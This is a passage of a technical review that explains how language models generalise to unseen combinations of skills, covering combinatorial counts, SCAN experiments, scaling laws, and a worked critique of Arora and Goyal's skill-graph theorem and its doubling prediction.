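# Why language models can combine skills: theories of compositional generalisation and the number of skill combinations

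## The number of skill combinations and what a theory has to explain

A language model is a computer program trained on very large collections of writing to predict the next word of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. People give them tasks that require several skills at once, such as explaining a tax rule in rhyme or finding the error in a program whose comments are in Portuguese. Many of these combinations probably never occurred in the training text, yet the models often manage them. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, which means succeeding on combinations that were absent from training when their parts were present. It needs explaining because there are far more possible combinations than any training collection could hold. There are at least six explanations, which differ on how new the combinations are and how many of them a model has to see before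 it can manage the rest.

### Skills, combinations and emergence

A skill is an ability that someone can name and test on its own. The boundaries between skills are partly a matter of choice. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *SKILL-MIX*, picked 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, that each have a Wikipedia entry or listing. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, use broader skills, such as mathematical calculation and code debugging. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, use narrower ones, such as inserting one value into a list.

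The choice of skill list fixes n, the number of skills available, and a finer list makes n larger. It also affects k, the number of skills a task requires. Long multiplication, for example, is one skill on a coarse list and three or four on a fine one. A k-skill combination is a set of k skills that one task requires together. A model's competence at a skill or combination is the share of test questions involving it that the model answers correctly.

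Emergence is the appearance of an ability as developers train a model for longer or make it larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, used the word more narrowly, for abilities that are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, prefer the term "slow emergence" because they hold that most abilities improve gradually. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, think both sides are wrong to focus on the shape of test-score curves, and would prefer evidence of a new mechanism inside the network. The broad sense is the useful one for skill combinations, because researchers disagree about whether they appear suddenly.

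### Prediction loss and scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probabilities of the words that actually came next. Error is usually measured by the prediction loss, or cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, averaged over the text. If the model gave that word a probability of one half, the loss at that point is ln 2, about 0.69, and if it gave a probability of one, the loss is zero.

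No model can reach zero on average, because writers have real choices about what to put next. The loss therefore has two parts:

prediction loss = unpredictability of language + excess loss

The first part would remain even if the model predicted exactly how often people choose each word. The excess loss comes from the model's errors.

A scaling law is an empirical formula for how the loss falls as parameters and training data grow. In its simplest form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it, the loss equals a fixed floor plus a term A × C^(−α), where C is the amount of data, computation or parameters and α is usually small. Arora and Goyal quote the version for the Chinchilla models of 2022, with data in tokens (words or pieces of words):

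loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / (parameters)^0.34 + 410.7 / (training tokens)^0.28

For a model with 10^10 parameters and 10^12 training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.95, of which 0.34 is excess. If both quantities are ten times larger, the loss is 1.78, of which 0.17 is excess. The total falls by only 9 per cent, but the part due to the model's errors halves. A change that looks small on a loss curve can therefore go with a large change in what a model gets right.

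The constants are specific to one family of models, but *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes the general pattern as holding over many orders of magnitude. The cause of the pattern is still an open question. One popular suggestion is that it comes from power laws already present in the data, like the one that governs word frequencies. The formula describes an average over all text and has no term for skills or combinations of them, so drawing conclusions about skills from it takes extra assumptions.

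### How many combinations there are

If a task uses k skills one after another, and any of n skills can fill each position, there are n^k possible sequences. This total includes sequences that repeat a skill, and it counts "translate, then summarise" and "summarise, then translate" as two sequences. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) uses this count to conclude that a system cannot feasibly learn every such task from scratch.

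A request to use five rhetorical devices in one paragraph is different, since the order is free and no device occurs twice. There are n choices for the first skill, n − 1 for the second, and so on down to n − k + 1. That procedure produces every set k! times, once for each ordering, so the number of distinct sets is

C(n,k) = n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1) / k!

which is about n^k / k! when k is much smaller than n. The 101 skills of *SKILL-MIX*, five at a time, give 79,208,745 sets. Ten thousand skills, eight at a time, give about 2.5 × 10^27.

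For a fixed k, the number of combinations grows only polynomially with n, so doubling the number of skills multiplies it by about 2^k. It grows exponentially with k when n is fixed, because each additional skill in a combination multiplies n^k by n. If the sets are unordered, the multiplier is (n − k)/(k + 1), which shrinks as k grows but stays large while k is much smaller than n. With 10,000 skills to choose from, going from sets of eight to sets of nine multiplies the number of sets by about 1,110.

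We can estimate how many of these combinations a training collection could display. Let m be the number of skills a reader needs to understand one text. (Arora and Goyal write k for this number and k' for the number combined.) Such a text displays C(m,k) combinations of k skills. With m = 10 and k = 8 that is 45, so 10^13 texts display at most 4.5 × 10^14 sets of eight. This estimate is deliberately generous. At fifty words each, the texts would total 500 trillion words, and the bound assumes that no two texts display the same set of eight. For 10,000 skills, the same calculation gives the following results at other values of k.

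| Skills combined (k) | Possible sets | Most displays in 10^13 texts | Displays per possible set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^7 | 4.5 × 10^14 | 9 million |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^11 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 7,200 |
| 4 | 4.2 × 10^14 | 2.1 × 10^15 | 5 |
| 5 | 8.3 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 4.5 × 10^14 | 0.0000000000002 |

The switch from "could have seen everything" to "can have seen almost nothing" happens between four and five skills, so the argument depends on the numbers chosen. Arora and Goyal illustrate it with four skills out of tens of thousands. At 10,000 skills this very loose bound allows full coverage, but at 50,000 it caps coverage at under 1 per cent. A training collection could contain all 79 million *SKILL-MIX* sets many times over if texts displayed them evenly, so Yu and colleagues also rely on how rarely their skills and topics occur.

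### What the count leaves open

When k is large enough, a model that succeeds on even a tenth of the possible skill combinations must, as Arora and Goyal put it, have acquired many that never appeared in training. It therefore cannot be relying on a stored example of each. But the number of combinations would be the same for a model that failed on every unseen one, so experiments are needed to establish whether models succeed, and a theory is needed to explain how.

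The count also wrongly treats all combinations as equally likely. Wei, Du and colleagues describe complex combinations as following a long-tailed power law, with a few common ones and a great many rare ones. Training texts repeat the common combinations, so they cover fewer of the possible combinations than the bound allows. But users also mostly ask for common things, so a model may have seen a much larger share of what people want from it than of what is possible. A test that draws its skills at random avoids this overlap with training, but it asks for combinations that hardly anyone needs.

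Some unseen combinations are also closer to the training data than others. A set of eight skills counts as new whether it shares seven skills with a training example or none. For any set of eight drawn from 10,000 skills, 79,936 other sets differ from it by a single skill. As the table implies, a set of eight that appears in no text may still consist entirely of pairs and triples that appeared thousands of times in training. Much of the disagreement between theories is about whether this kind of overlap is enough for a model to combine all eight skills.

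There is some evidence that familiarity with pairs matters. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, on synthetic images that each show a target object together with something else. They scored 200,000 pairs by log[p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))], which measures how much more often two words occur together in the training captions than their individual frequencies would predict. CLIP's accuracy at naming the target was 14 percentage points lower for the least associated 5 per cent of pairs than for the most associated 5 per cent. Larger models did only slightly better, with the gap going from 14.8 points to 13.4 across four sizes. The result is suggestive at most, because CLIP is not a language model and recognising an object in an unusual pairing is very different from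 carrying out two skills together.

Finally, a set of skills is a poor description of many tasks. He et al. draw each task as a graph whose arrows show which steps use the results of others. A chain may repeat one skill or alternate between several, or the work may split into branches whose results must be combined later. In their experiments, the branching tasks were the hardest, even though models solved the individual steps almost perfectly. Neither n^k nor C(n,k) reflects that difference.

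### From systematicity to SCAN

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem well before language models existed. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised the neural networks then known as connectionist models. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and called this property systematicity. A learner who had only memorised a phrase book would lack it, because one can learn any page of a phrase book without learning the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that a part makes roughly the same contribution wherever it occurs. A mind built this way that understands the first sentence can also understand the second, whereas a network that learns associations between inputs and outputs may or may not.

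Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that the theory of such networks gave no reason why a network should behave systematically, though they did not deny that one could, as Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) stress in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with just four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four covers the whole language but doesn't explain why a speaker who has one of them should have the other three.

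*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) identifies two common replies: specialised networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed, and people can be less so. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts another reply, from the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa. He pointed out that even a machine with separate symbols for John, Mary and loving need not be able to form both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so having parts does not guarantee systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that such a machine is possible, but it would need an extra rule to block one of the sentences, and they take systematicity to be the default for symbols but not for networks. These arguments do not settle what happens inside a modern model, but they do mean that a high score on unseen combinations is evidence about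 behaviour, and that quite different mechanisms might produce the same score.

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) addressed the dispute with an experiment. They created a small artificial language, SCAN, whose 13 words form 20,910 commands. Each command translates into one fixed sequence of actions, so "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, a standard design for machine translation at the time, on some of the commands and tested them on others. The results depended heavily on which commands they left out of training.

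| Training commands | Test commands | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random 80% | The remaining 20% | 99.7% |
| Random 4%, 2% or 1% | Other commands | 93%, 54% or 5% |
| All that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 | 13.8% |
| "Turn left" only by itself; other actions in full | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.0% |
| "Jump" only by itself; other actions in full | Longer commands with "jump" | 0.08% |
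| The same plus 8, 16 or 32 longer "jump" commands (a different network) | Other "jump" commands | 38.3%, 77.8% or 88.4% |

The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" is the most instructive. In both cases the network had learned the single command and was trained on words like "twice" applied to other actions. But the turning action also appeared in many other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas the jumping action appeared only by itself. Even the successful networks made odd errors. One translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

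*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that success on SCAN does not necessarily show strong generalisation. Later tests controlled difficulty more finely. In *-CFQ*, Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) had transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, turn English questions into database queries. They kept individual grammar rules about equally common in training and test, but varied how much the combinations of rules differed between the two. With up to nearly 900,000 training examples, a moderate difference in combinations still produced around ten times as many errors as no difference.

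Those networks were small and trained only on the test language, so their scores are a poor guide to models trained on a large part of the internet. The method of testing networks on new combinations of familiar parts to see where they fail has remained more useful than the scores.

### Five things a theory should predict

Saying that a model "combines its skills" describes what it does without explaining it. A theory is useful if it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong, and there are five places to look for such predictions.

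1. Which unseen combinations succeed. Anyone who knew only that training contained both parts would have predicted the same score for "turn left" and "jump". The actual scores were 90 per cent and almost nothing.

2. How success falls as k grows. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, gave the model LLaMA-2-13B-Chat extra training on texts that combined up to three skills, then asked it to combine skills from other categories. It earned full marks 96 per cent of the time for one skill, then 78, 37, 9 and 2 per cent for two, three, four and five. If each skill had simply succeeded 96 per cent of the time regardless of the others, five together would have succeeded about 82 per cent of the time. Part of the gap may be due to the tight length limit, but plainly something happens in combination that single-skill scores do not reveal. The decline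 can also be gentler. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a model trained on arithmetic puzzles with three and four numbers solved nearly 70 per cent of puzzles with five and about 40 per cent with six, though it had 32 attempts at each.

3. How many combinations training must contain. In SCAN the step from 2 to 4 per cent of the commands, roughly 420 to 840 examples, raised accuracy from 54 to 93 per cent. What matters more is how the required number grows. If it grows like n^k, no collection of text will ever be large enough; if it grows roughly in line with n, existing ones may be ample. A theory should also predict whether the number drops when a model produces written steps, meaning intermediate results that it puts down as text before its answer.

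4. When combinations appear relative to their parts. They might improve alongside the parts, lag behind them, or wait until every part is nearly perfect. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* is one of the few studies to track this directly. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), two small models learned to reason from facts stored in their parameters and, separately, from facts in the prompt. Their ability to do both in one task grew to some extent as the two parts improved. Reasoning from the prompt came early, and the combined task was among the slower ones.

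5. What a change in data or training method does. He and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, on either single operations or whole sequences of them. Practice on single operations did little for sequences, while practice on sequences largely preserved or improved the single operations too. Training on worked solutions did well at the lengths it covered and fell away sharply on longer problems, where reinforcement learning held up better. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning brought no gain on chained problems unless earlier training had included some chained examples, even though the model already had the separate skills. That conflicts with an earlier study, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to chain skills it already had. A theory of combination should be able to identify the difference between the two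 set-ups that produced opposite results.

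## The view that lower prediction loss improves combinations too

Arora and Goyal explain skill combination using only a model's prediction loss, without considering how the network works. They argue that when the loss falls, competence must rise on most skills and most combinations of skills, because ordinary text mixes skills so thoroughly that the remaining errors cannot all be concentrated in a few skills or combinations. They prove a theorem about random graphs to this effect, from which they predict that the number of skills a model can combine at a given competence should double each time developers make the model and its training data ten times larger. The core of the proof is short and correct, but it is less clear that it explains compositional generalisation, because the assumptions already contain much of the conclusion.

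### Misunderstandings and excess loss

The theory starts from a sentence that the computer scientist Terry Winograd published in 1971, about city councilmen who refused demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". Grammatically, "they" could mean either group, but a reader who knows something about councils and demonstrations is certain that it means the councilmen. If someone adds the question "Who feared violence?" with two possible answers, that reader's loss on it is therefore zero. A model that gives each answer a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, all of it excess. Ambiguous pronouns are common, so a model that cannot resolve them has excess loss in many places.

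Chen and Arora (2024) give a second example in *Emergent behaviors in LLMs and our current understanding*, lecture slides from a Princeton course. A glass falls off a table onto a marble floor. If people continue the sentence with "shattered" seven times in eight and "bounced" once in eight, but a model reverses the two probabilities, its excess loss at that word is ¾ × log₂ 7, or about 2.1 bits. A model with an average excess of 0.1 bits per word could make a mistake this large on at most about one word in twenty.

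Arora and Goyal imagine that some unknown process has added multiple-choice questions to every text, enough to test whether the model understood it. They assume that the model's average loss on these questions tracks its excess loss on ordinary words, because a model that mistakes what "they" refers to will often predict the following sentences badly too. This is plausible, but some of the excess loss comes from surnames, dates and quirks of style, which have little to do with understanding. If those errors shrink at a different rate from misunderstandings, the assumption fails to that extent.

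### The skill graph

Arora and Goyal next define the skill graph, a bipartite graph with texts on one side and skills on the other. Each text is between a paragraph and a few pages long, and a line joins it to each skill needed to understand it. The real graph is unknown, so they assume that each text starts as m skills drawn independently at random from the list, which an unspecified process then turns into a text that needs exactly those skills.

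They assume random draws because a hard skill appears in many different contexts. Ambiguous pronouns picked at random from a large collection of text would turn up in a story about a council, a recipe and a match report, each involving different background knowledge. In a short talk, *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, Arora (2023) singles out this random mixing as the important point about the graph.

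A model's competence at a skill is the share of the texts joined to that skill whose questions it answers correctly. A wrong answer counts against every skill in the text, so if a text needs five skills and the model fails because of one of them, the failure counts against all five and against all ten pairs among them. Arora and Goyal describe this accounting as conservative, and it lets them avoid defining what combining skills means. A single skill is never tested by itself in this theory, because every test text also requires m − 1 other skills.

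### Why an average is not enough

A text counts as an error if the model's total loss on its questions is at least ½. If the average loss per text is δ, the share of texts that count as errors, θ, is at most 2δ, since a larger share would push the average above δ. The remaining problem is to derive the model's error on individual skills from θ.

The bad texts are not a random sample of all texts, because the model trained on text from the same source and what it learned there affects which texts it gets wrong. If they were random, every skill would have an error close to θ, but the model might instead fail on nearly every ironic text and on almost nothing else. No one can describe the set of bad texts in advance, so the proof has to work for every set that could occur.

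Averaging over skills is possible in the simplest case, where all skills are equally common, although Arora and Goyal conclude that it cannot be done at all. Each bad text has m lines, so bad texts account for a share θ of all the lines, whichever texts they are, and the mean error over skills is θ. But the mean does not determine the spread. With a mean of 10 per cent, a fifth of the skills could have an error of 50 per cent while the others have none. Averaging therefore guarantees only that at least 80 per cent of skills have an error of at most 50 per cent, and the theorem improves on that figure.

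### The main theorem

The theorem uses four quantities:

- θ is the share of texts with errors.
- m is the number of skills needed to understand one text.
- α is the share of skills that the guarantee leaves out. With α = 0.2, it covers at least 80 per cent of them.
- β is the factor by which a covered skill's error may exceed θ, so the guaranteed limit on its error is βθ.

It also uses two standard functions, with logarithms to base 2. The first is the entropy, H(θ) = θ log(1/θ) + (1 − θ) log(1/(1 − θ)). There are about 2^(H(θ)N) ways to choose θN bad texts out of N. The second is the divergence, KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). If each of L random draws succeeds with probability q, the chance that a larger share p of them succeed is about 2^(−L·KL(p‖q)).

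In the report's symbols, Arora and Goyal print their condition as

H(θ) + mθ [H(βα) − βα log(1/α) − (1 − βα) log(1/(1 − α))] < 0

The square bracket is a divergence with its sign reversed. To see this, write out KL(βα‖α) and split each logarithm of a fraction in two. The terms in log βα and log(1 − βα) add up to −H(βα), and the others are βα log(1/α) and (1 − βα) log(1/(1 − α)). The condition is therefore

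H(θ) < mθ · KL(βα‖α)

When it holds and there are far more texts than skills, at least a fraction 1 − α of the skills have an error of at most βθ. This is true for almost every graph the random draws could produce, and for every choice of bad texts in it.

The proof uses the probabilistic method, which proves that a random object almost certainly has no flaw of a given kind by showing that the expected number of such flaws is close to zero. Here, a flaw is a set of θN texts and a set of αn skills where the skills receive a share βα or more of the texts' lines, when they would receive a share α by chance. If more than αn skills had an error above βθ, any αn of them would make up such a flaw.

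For one particular choice of texts and skills, the texts have mθN lines, each of which lands among the chosen skills with probability α. The chance that a share βα or more land there is about 2^(−mθN·KL(βα‖α)). There are about 2^(H(θ)N) ways to choose the texts. The ways to choose the skills number at most 2^n, which is negligible when N is much larger than n. Multiplying gives an expected number of flaws of about

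2^(N[H(θ) − mθ·KL(βα‖α)])

If the expression in square brackets is negative, this shrinks towards zero as N grows. The model might fail on any of a huge number of sets of texts, but the probability of a bad pile-up for each set is small enough to outweigh the number of sets.

If θ = 0.1, m = 8 and α = 0.2, then H(θ) is 0.469 and mθ is 0.8, so the divergence has to exceed 0.586. It reaches that value when βα is about 0.613, so the worst fifth of the skills can receive at most 61 per cent of the lines from bad texts. Dividing by α gives β ≈ 3.07, and βθ is about 0.31. At least 80 per cent of skills therefore have an error of at most about 31 per cent. With m = 16, the limit falls to about 24 per cent. The same calculation gives the following limits for other values, each covering at least 80 per cent of skills.

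| Texts with errors (θ) | Limit from averaging alone | m = 4 | m = 8 | m = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 100% | 72% | 56% | 45% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 31% | 24% |
| 5% | 25% | 21% | 16% | 13% |

The theorem improves modestly on averaging, but with m = 2 and θ = 0.1 it gives no improvement at this value of α. More skills per text help because each bad text spreads its lines over more skills, which makes it harder for the lines to concentrate on a few. Arora and Goyal take this as an argument for training on complex writing, such as college textbooks, because a larger m gives a stronger guarantee at the same loss. But text that needs more skills is presumably harder to predict, so switching to it would probably raise the loss.

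The result extends to skills that differ in frequency. The proof treats a common skill as many identical copies, so the guarantee covers 80 per cent of skill uses rather than 80 per cent of distinct skills. It can therefore exclude all the rare skills, even if there are many of them. By the same reasoning, models should tend to learn combinations of common skills before combinations of rare ones.

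### How low the loss has to be

The Chinchilla formula gives an excess loss of 0.34 for a model with 10^10 parameters and 10^12 training tokens. If the loss on the imagined questions is the same, θ could be as high as 68 per cent. For m = 8 and α = 0.2, the theorem's limit is then above 100 per cent, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Reducing θ to 10 per cent requires an excess loss of 0.05. If parameters and data contribute equally to that loss, the formula requires about 2.4 trillion parameters and 1.1 quadrillion tokens.

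The second figure depends heavily on the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph and refitted the formula. They found that the original fit was poor, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the early stopping. The new exponents are 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, compared with 0.34 and 0.28 in the original. With the new constants, an excess loss of 0.05 takes about 2.1 trillion parameters and 28 trillion tokens, which is far less text than the original constants require.

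Arora and Goyal rely only on the general shape of the scaling law, in which excess loss falls as a power of model size and the amount of training data. Their more interesting claim is about how competence changes with scale, and the starting level of competence matters less for that claim.

### Joining texts, and the doubling prediction

To get from single skills to combinations, they shuffle the test texts, divide them into groups of k, and join each group end to end into one long text. Each long text uses km randomly drawn skills, which can also be seen as m randomly drawn combinations of k skills. They then treat each combination as a single skill, so the long texts and the combinations form a skill graph of the kind the theorem covers, with m combinations per long text.

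A long text counts as an error if any question in it has a wrong answer. If a share θ of the original texts contain errors, at most a share kθ of the long texts do. The theorem therefore applies with θ replaced by kθ and m unchanged.

Suppose that a tenfold scale-up halves the excess loss, and θ with it. For pairs of skills, kθ is then 2 × θ/2, which equals the original θ, so pairs have the guarantee that single skills had before the scale-up. In the case above, with m = 8, θ starts at 10 per cent, and at least 80 per cent of single skills have an error of at most 31 per cent. After one scale-up, θ is 5 per cent and the same limit holds for at least 80 per cent of pairs. After two, it holds for at least 80 per cent of sets of four, and after three, for at least 80 per cent of sets of eight. In general, after s tenfold scale-ups, combinations of 2^s skills have the guarantee that single skills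 had at the start.

Each doubling requires both the model and the training data to grow tenfold. Going from 10^10 to 10^11 parameters while keeping 10^12 tokens lowers the excess loss only from 0.34 to 0.25. People often omit the data requirement when they restate the result. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) attributes the doubling to a tenfold increase in parameters, as Arora and Goyal do in one passage, while Chen and Arora state the full condition. Since training computation grows roughly with the product of parameters and tokens, each doubling takes about a hundred times as much computation as the last.

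The factor of two is approximate. With the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues found, a tenfold scale-up divides the excess loss by 2.2 to 2.3, so three such scale-ups would multiply the number of skills by 11 or 12 rather than 8. There is also evidence that the Chinchilla formula has slightly the wrong shape. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to two sets of training runs, with 404 and 134 combinations of model size and data. The Chinchilla formula adds a term for model size to a term for data, but in these runs increasing both together lowered the loss by more than such a sum allows. When fitted without the largest runs, the formula had a typical error on them of about 2.5 per cent in one set and 5 per cent in the other.

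Errors of that size matter because the theory depends on the excess loss, which is a small part of the total. If the total loss is 1.95 and the excess is 0.34, a 2 per cent error in the total is more than a tenth of the excess. But under the correction that Videau and colleagues propose, which raises the sum of the two terms to a power, the excess still shrinks by a roughly constant factor when size and data grow together. The number of skills would then still multiply with each scale-up, though perhaps by a factor other than two.

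### An error in the closing illustration

Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 skills, in which a model trained on 10^10 tokens is good at individual skills. A larger model trained on 10^13 tokens should then be good at most sets of eight skills. To show that most of these sets cannot have appeared in training, they compare 10^10 × 10^8, which is 10^18, with (10^4)^8, which is 10^32.

The factor of 10^8 is a mistake. It comes from counting eight tenfold scale-ups, since according to the passage, reaching combinations of k skills takes k orders of magnitude. Under the paper's rule that each tenfold scale-up doubles k, it takes log₂ k scale-ups, which is three for k = 8. The example's figure of 10^13 tokens is consistent with three scale-ups, so only the comparison is wrong. It should be between 10^10 × 10^3 = 10^13 tokens and (10^4)^8 = 10^32 ordered combinations.

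The correction strengthens the argument because it widens the gap from 14 orders of magnitude to 19. If the model is good at most sets of eight skills, it must have learned nearly all of them without a training example. The example omits the requirement that the model's parameters also grow a thousandfold.

### Working together or side by side

The joining step has a more serious problem. Suppose a long text consists of a paragraph that needs irony followed by an unrelated paragraph that needs long division. If a model answers the questions on both, the theory counts it as able to combine irony and long division, even though the two skills never had to interact. The model would pass even if it could never write an ironic remark about long division.

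Simple arithmetic explains the doubling without the graph. A model that gets 90 per cent of texts right has a 10 per cent chance of failing on one text. If its error rate halves, it can attempt two texts with about the same chance of at least one failure, and if the rate halves again, it can attempt four. The same is true of a typist who makes half as many mistakes per page. The theorem adds a limit on how unevenly the failures can fall across combinations.

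Arora and Goyal also define competence at a combination of k skills within a single text, for k up to m. This is much closer to what people mean by combining skills, and it needs no joining. Each text counts as a failure for every combination of skills in it if it contains an error, and as a success otherwise. If all skills are equally common, the mean error over k-skill combinations is therefore exactly θ for every k up to m. Averaging alone then gives a better guarantee than joining. At θ = 5 per cent, at least 80 per cent of pairs have an error of at most 25 per cent within single texts, compared with the 31 per cent that joining gives for pairs spread across two texts.

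On this definition, models do as well on combinations as on single skills at any scale, because of how the theory scores single skills. With m = 8, every question about one skill is about a text that needs eight, so naming a second skill makes the test no harder. The fall from 96 per cent to 2 per cent in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that adding skills does make a test harder when the single-skill test isolates one skill.

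Those scores do not refute the theorem, which is about answering questions on given texts, because the model in that experiment had to write its own texts. Arora and Goyal leave generation to future work. But this gap also weakens the prediction that the number of skills doubles with each scale-up. The tests of that prediction ask models to write a text using k named skills, and the theorem has no implications for how well they will do. The number might still double in such tests, as the theory suggests, but the theory does not prove that it will.

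### Whether the argument assumes generalisation

The theory assumes that each text draws eight skills at random from 10,000, so almost every text outside the training data combines eight skills that never appeared together in training. Scaling laws describe the loss on such held-out texts, which falls with scale. Under this assumption, the falling loss implies that models get better at new combinations, even without the theorem. The theorem adds that the improvement must extend to most skills.

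Arora and Goyal acknowledge that assuming scaling laws gives them "the luxury of ignoring issues of training and generalization". In their account, the scaling law implies slingshot generalisation, their term for a model becoming more competent at each skill than the amount of training data for that skill would seem to justify.

They illustrate it with a thought experiment in which each text uses exactly one of S skills and each skill has an equal share of the D training tokens. Under the scaling law, the average error of a model trained on all the tokens shrinks like 1/D^0.28. A separate model for one skill would have only D/S tokens, so its error would shrink like (S/D)^0.28, which is larger by a factor of S^0.28, or about 13 for 10,000 skills. By the usual limits of learning theory, the error on a skill learned from D/S examples should be at least about √(S/D). Joint training can appear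 to break this limit, because the scaling law predicts a lower error when S is much larger than D^0.44.

There is no contradiction, because the limit applies to a learner with no inductive bias, or built-in or acquired tendency to prefer some solutions to others. A model trained on many skills can learn structure they share, much as a person finds a sixth language easier to learn than a second. But this explanation is an inference from the scaling law. It names whatever makes joint training so effective without identifying it, so it leaves open why models can combine skills. The thought experiment also assumes that a model trained on one skill would follow the same law as a model trained on all of them.

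Still, the charge of circularity goes too far. Researchers have repeatedly measured falling loss on held-out text. If text did mix skills at random, these measurements would be strong evidence that models generalise to new combinations, and pointing that out would be a contribution. The argument therefore depends mainly on the assumption of random mixing, which nobody has measured.

Real text probably does not mix skills that way. An article about a demonstration is likely to need knowledge of permits and the police and unlikely to need knowledge of beekeeping. If combinations follow the long-tailed pattern that Wei, Du and colleagues describe, held-out texts mostly repeat familiar combinations, so loss can fall a long way while the model still fails on unfamiliar ones. If 1 per cent of texts need a combination that was absent from training, failing on all of them adds only one percentage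 point to θ.

Arora and Goyal partly allow for this by dividing text into clusters, such as everyday writing, science and computer code, and assuming that skills mix randomly within each cluster. Each text belongs to one cluster, though a skill may appear in several. This makes the assumption more believable but narrows the conclusion. The guarantee for each cluster covers only combinations that occur within it, so it may not cover a request to explain a tax rule in rhyme, which combines skills from different kinds of writing. The theory also cannot predict how quickly the loss will fall in any one cluster, since scaling laws describe the total loss.

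### What equal losses can conceal

In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) tested how well models with a low average loss handle strings unlike those in their training data. They trained small transformers on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the letters occur equally often, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the models openings such as "abaa", which break the second rule and so never occur in training, and checked whether the completed strings still followed the first rule. They did 43.7 per cent of the time.

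The researchers also trained two more kinds of model, one with an added training signal that encouraged this behaviour and one with a signal that discouraged it. All three kinds reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings but differed widely in how often they kept to the first rule. This was possible because loss does not depend on how a model handles inputs that never occur. Reizinger and colleagues also prove that when such inputs are very rare rather than absent, a model can come arbitrarily close to the true distribution of text and still lack an ability that a perfect copy would have.

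The strings are a toy example, and obeying half of a broken rule is a strange task, but the same argument applies to a random set of eight skills, which is also a very improbable input. If models handle such sets well, low loss alone doesn't explain it. Something about the network or the way it learns must favour solutions that extend to them. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) presents evidence that this kind of bias matters in practice. Larger models did better on later tasks than smaller ones with the same loss, and models from standard training did better than models deliberately trained to reach the same loss in a worse way.

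None of this contradicts the theorem. Arora and Goyal say that their definition of competence, and therefore their guarantee, covers only texts from the same distribution as the data. Even on such texts, a model may fail to learn many skills and combinations, and on some fraction of texts it may misapply the ones it has learned. They add that the theory may underestimate models, because it does not account for how transformers work. Chen and Arora likewise describe the theorem's curves as the minimum guaranteed competence.

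### Reception and restatements

Short accounts of the result tend to make stronger claims than the paper does. The abstract of Arora's 2024 ICLR talk, *Emergence of unexpected complex skills in LLMs*, describes a rigorous proof that a model will be able to combine k skills "when solving new tasks", with k roughly doubling with each order-of-magnitude increase in scale. "New tasks" suggests requests unlike anything in the data, which is the case the paper excludes. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) stays closer to the paper, citing Arora and Goyal for the proposal that combinations emerge at the same rate as elementary skills.

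Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024) brought the theory to a wider audience. Sébastien Bubeck, then a mathematician at Microsoft Research, told the magazine that the assumptions were "not crazy by any means". The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton was more enthusiastic, but he mainly praised the evidence that GPT-4 could write texts combining skills and topics in ways that almost certainly did not occur in its training data. That evidence comes from tests and does not depend on the theorem.

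The article's example of new combinations is weaker than it looks. It counts a trillion combinations of four skills out of 1,000, but there are only 41 billion if order is ignored. About 200 million texts that use ten skills each could display all of these combinations if they were spread evenly across the texts.

Later work on the skill graph has mostly tried to extend it. The clearest omission was training, since Arora and Goyal begin with a model that already has a low loss. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) adds a process by which a learner acquires skills from texts one after another. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) adds links between skills, so that a model can combine two skills only if a path connects them.

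## The view that combinations work once every part is reliable

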